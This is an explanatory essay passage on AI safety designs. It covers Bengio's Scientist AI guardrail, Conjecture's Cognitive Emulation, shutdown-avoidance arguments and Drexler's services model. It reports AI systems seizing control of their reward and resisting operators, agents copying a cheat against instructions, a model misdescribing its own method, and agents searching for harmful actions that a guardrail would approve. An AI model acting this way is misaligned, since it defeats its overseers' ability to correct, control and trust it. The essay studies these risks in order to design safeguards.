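Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, also helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, but his own proposal starts from the goals that AI systems learn. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues see dangers in both of the usual ways to train language models.

The first step of training teaches a model to imitate people, who sometimes lie and usually try to protect themselves. A system that learned these habits could run many copies of itself and communicate far faster than a person, so even ordinary human flaws could become dangerous. Later training rewards the model for results or for answers people like, and the model may learn to get the reward without doing what people wanted. In the extreme case, it could take control of whatever issues the reward and then try to stop anyone from taking back control.

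The proposed alternative, Scientist AI, is meant to explain the world without acting in it. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses them to calculate how probable an answer is. The data includes text written by people, which the system should explain rather than continue. If someone wrote that a bridge is safe, for example, the system should assess whether the bridge is safe, whether the writer was mistaken, and whether the writer had a reason to lie.

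Such a system could act as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Suppose it considers two theories of how the action will turn out. The first has a probability of 70% and implies a 0.1% chance of harm. The second has a probability of 30% and implies a 10% chance. The overall chance of harm is

0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 10% ≈ 3.1%.

If people have set the limit at 1%, the guardrail blocks the action. A system that used only the most likely theory would have allowed it.

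A predictor can still influence the world, because people react to predictions. A forecast that a candidate will lose an election might come true because it discourages the candidate's supporters. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or where nobody sees its answer. They would also train it on an objective that does not depend on what happens after it answers, so that training does not reward it for steering events.

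Proponents of Scientist AI argue that more computing power would make it safer, because its training problem has a single best solution and extra computation brings the system closer to it. But a real system would only approximate that solution. Training also pushed the Go program KataGo towards unbeatable play, and attackers still found positions that it misjudged. If Scientist AI were used as a guardrail, an agent searching for harmful actions the guardrail would approve would be in a similar position to those attackers, so the guardrail's worst mistakes would matter more than its average accuracy.

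Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. The proposal meets more of the original demand than most current AI, since the system would not imitate people or try to please them. But it relies on neural networks and probabilities, so it does not offer the certainty of symbolic AI.

### Conjecture's human-like steps

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes a plan to build systems whose abilities people can predict and limit. Conjecture considered this a much simpler problem than giving a very powerful AI the right goals. According to *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, such a system would be good at chess for the same reasons people are, whereas the strongest current systems reason in opaque and possibly alien ways. Donald Michie had made a similar request for programs inside the human window.

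Chess programs that searched in an inhuman way soon became much stronger than those that imitated grandmasters, which suggests that building AI from human-like steps might make it less capable. A company that accepts this handicap may lose its customers to one that doesn't. On the other hand, people could predict roughly what a system built from human-like steps can do, which nobody could do for KataGo.

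It also isn't enough for a system to describe human-like steps, because it may not follow them. Claude, for example, explained addition the way schools teach it but added by a different method. Conjecture proposed building the steps into the system's structure, so that people could inspect what passes from one to the next.

Conjecture withheld most of the technical details because it thought its competitors were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. Reactions to *Cognitive Emulation* on the forum LessWrong were mixed. One reader liked the plan for being really different, while another complained that it was cut off from all other work on AI and would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful.

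Conjecture still uses the name *Cognitive Emulation*, but its meaning has become more modest. On its page of that name in August 2026, the company offered to automate business workflows. It trains language models for specific, predictable tasks and builds systems from components that use them sparingly. It still aims to limit each part, but now emphasizes reliability more than thinking like a person. This work therefore can't settle whether human-like reasoning makes a powerful AI safer.

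Conjecture and Bengio disagree less than they appear to. Conjecture wanted AI to reason the way people do, and Bengio worries mainly about AI that copies human desires, such as the wish to survive. A system could explain itself in steps that people can follow without having those desires.

### Does removing human motives remove the danger?

The last version of the objection to non-human minds is that nobody can trust them with goals. In the water tank example, a controller that always leaves the drain open meets the specification, since an empty tank can't overflow. But the specification omits that the owner presumably wanted some water in the tank and that the neighbours downhill do not want a flood.

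This failure isn't caused by human motives, so a system without them could fail in the same way, as EURISKO did with its self-crediting heuristic. Bengio and colleagues also accept a broader argument, made by Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a capable agent will tend to protect itself and seek power whatever its goal is. A switched-off controller can't keep the water down. If it understood this and could plan around its operators, it would have a reason to stop them from switching it off, even if it had never learned to fear death.

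This argument depends on what the agent can plan about. Stockfish always plays to win but never tries to stay switched on, because it searches only chess moves. Bengio and colleagues likewise suggest restricting what an agent knows, what it can do, and how far ahead it plans. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, such as keeping the water below 100 cm rather than as low as possible, which always leaves more to do. These limits make an agent safer whether or not it resembles a person, but they also make it less useful for open-ended work.

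Training on human text helps an AI system infer the unstated parts of a goal. A language model controlling the tank would very probably guess that the owner wants water in it, whereas a network trained only on water levels could not know this. A designer who rejects all learning from people has to write every such wish into the specification, the kind of work that occupied Cyc's builders for decades.

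A system can know what people want and still not do it. Vaid's agents were instructed not to cheat, but most of them copied a cheat after seeing one succeed. Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to separate knowledge from motive. It would learn from human text what people regard as harmful, much as an anthropologist can describe a taboo without sharing it. If that works, a system could know human values without having human-like motives. But that knowledge would still come from people, who would also have to decide which harms count and how much risk to accept.

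### Why tools become agents

A simpler way to avoid bad goals is to build only tools, which answer questions and leave the actions to people. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this in 2012 and compared such an AI to Google Maps, which proposes a route but doesn't drive the car. In the 2016 essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", the writer Gwern Branwen gave two reasons to think that such tools would become agents.

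One is economic. An agent can act at once, while a tool has to wait for a person. Suppose the tank's gatekeeper could only warn an operator, who might take five minutes to open the drain. The water could rise another 30 cm in that time, so the warning would have to come at 63 cm instead of 93, and much of the tank would go unused. An owner facing competition would soon connect the gatekeeper directly to the drain.

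Branwen's other reason is that agents can become more intelligent. A system learns faster if it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and what to spend its computing time on, and these are all actions. Bengio and colleagues reply that designing good experiments does not require an agent. A predictor can estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce the uncertainty between theories, and a scientist can then run the best one. That may be enough for research, but it does not address the economic argument. Bengio and colleagues accept that society may build agents anyway.

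Events since 2016 have mostly supported Branwen's argument. Companies turned chatbots into agents within a few years of ChatGPT's release, and even the Safeguarded AI programme now expects fleets of agents to write its proofs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to develop verified tools and software, but thinks these would be uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI.

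Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general abilities do not require one general agent. A company that needs a bridge can use separate services to propose designs, calculate loads, estimate costs and look for faults. Each service has a limited task and budget, and a point at which it is finished. Such services could also improve AI itself, with one suggesting new methods and another testing them. Some of the services might be agents, but none would need a long-term goal of its own. Dalrymple credits Drexler with an early version of the separation between specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution.

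Drexler was right that AI systems would divide work among specialised roles and call on separate programs, but he did not foresee how often the same general-purpose language model would fill most of the roles. Separate services are a good safeguard only if they fail in different ways, and copies of one model may miss the same errors. A proof checker or the tank's gatekeeper is a better safeguard because it works differently from the system it checks. However, people can use one only where they can write down what it should check.
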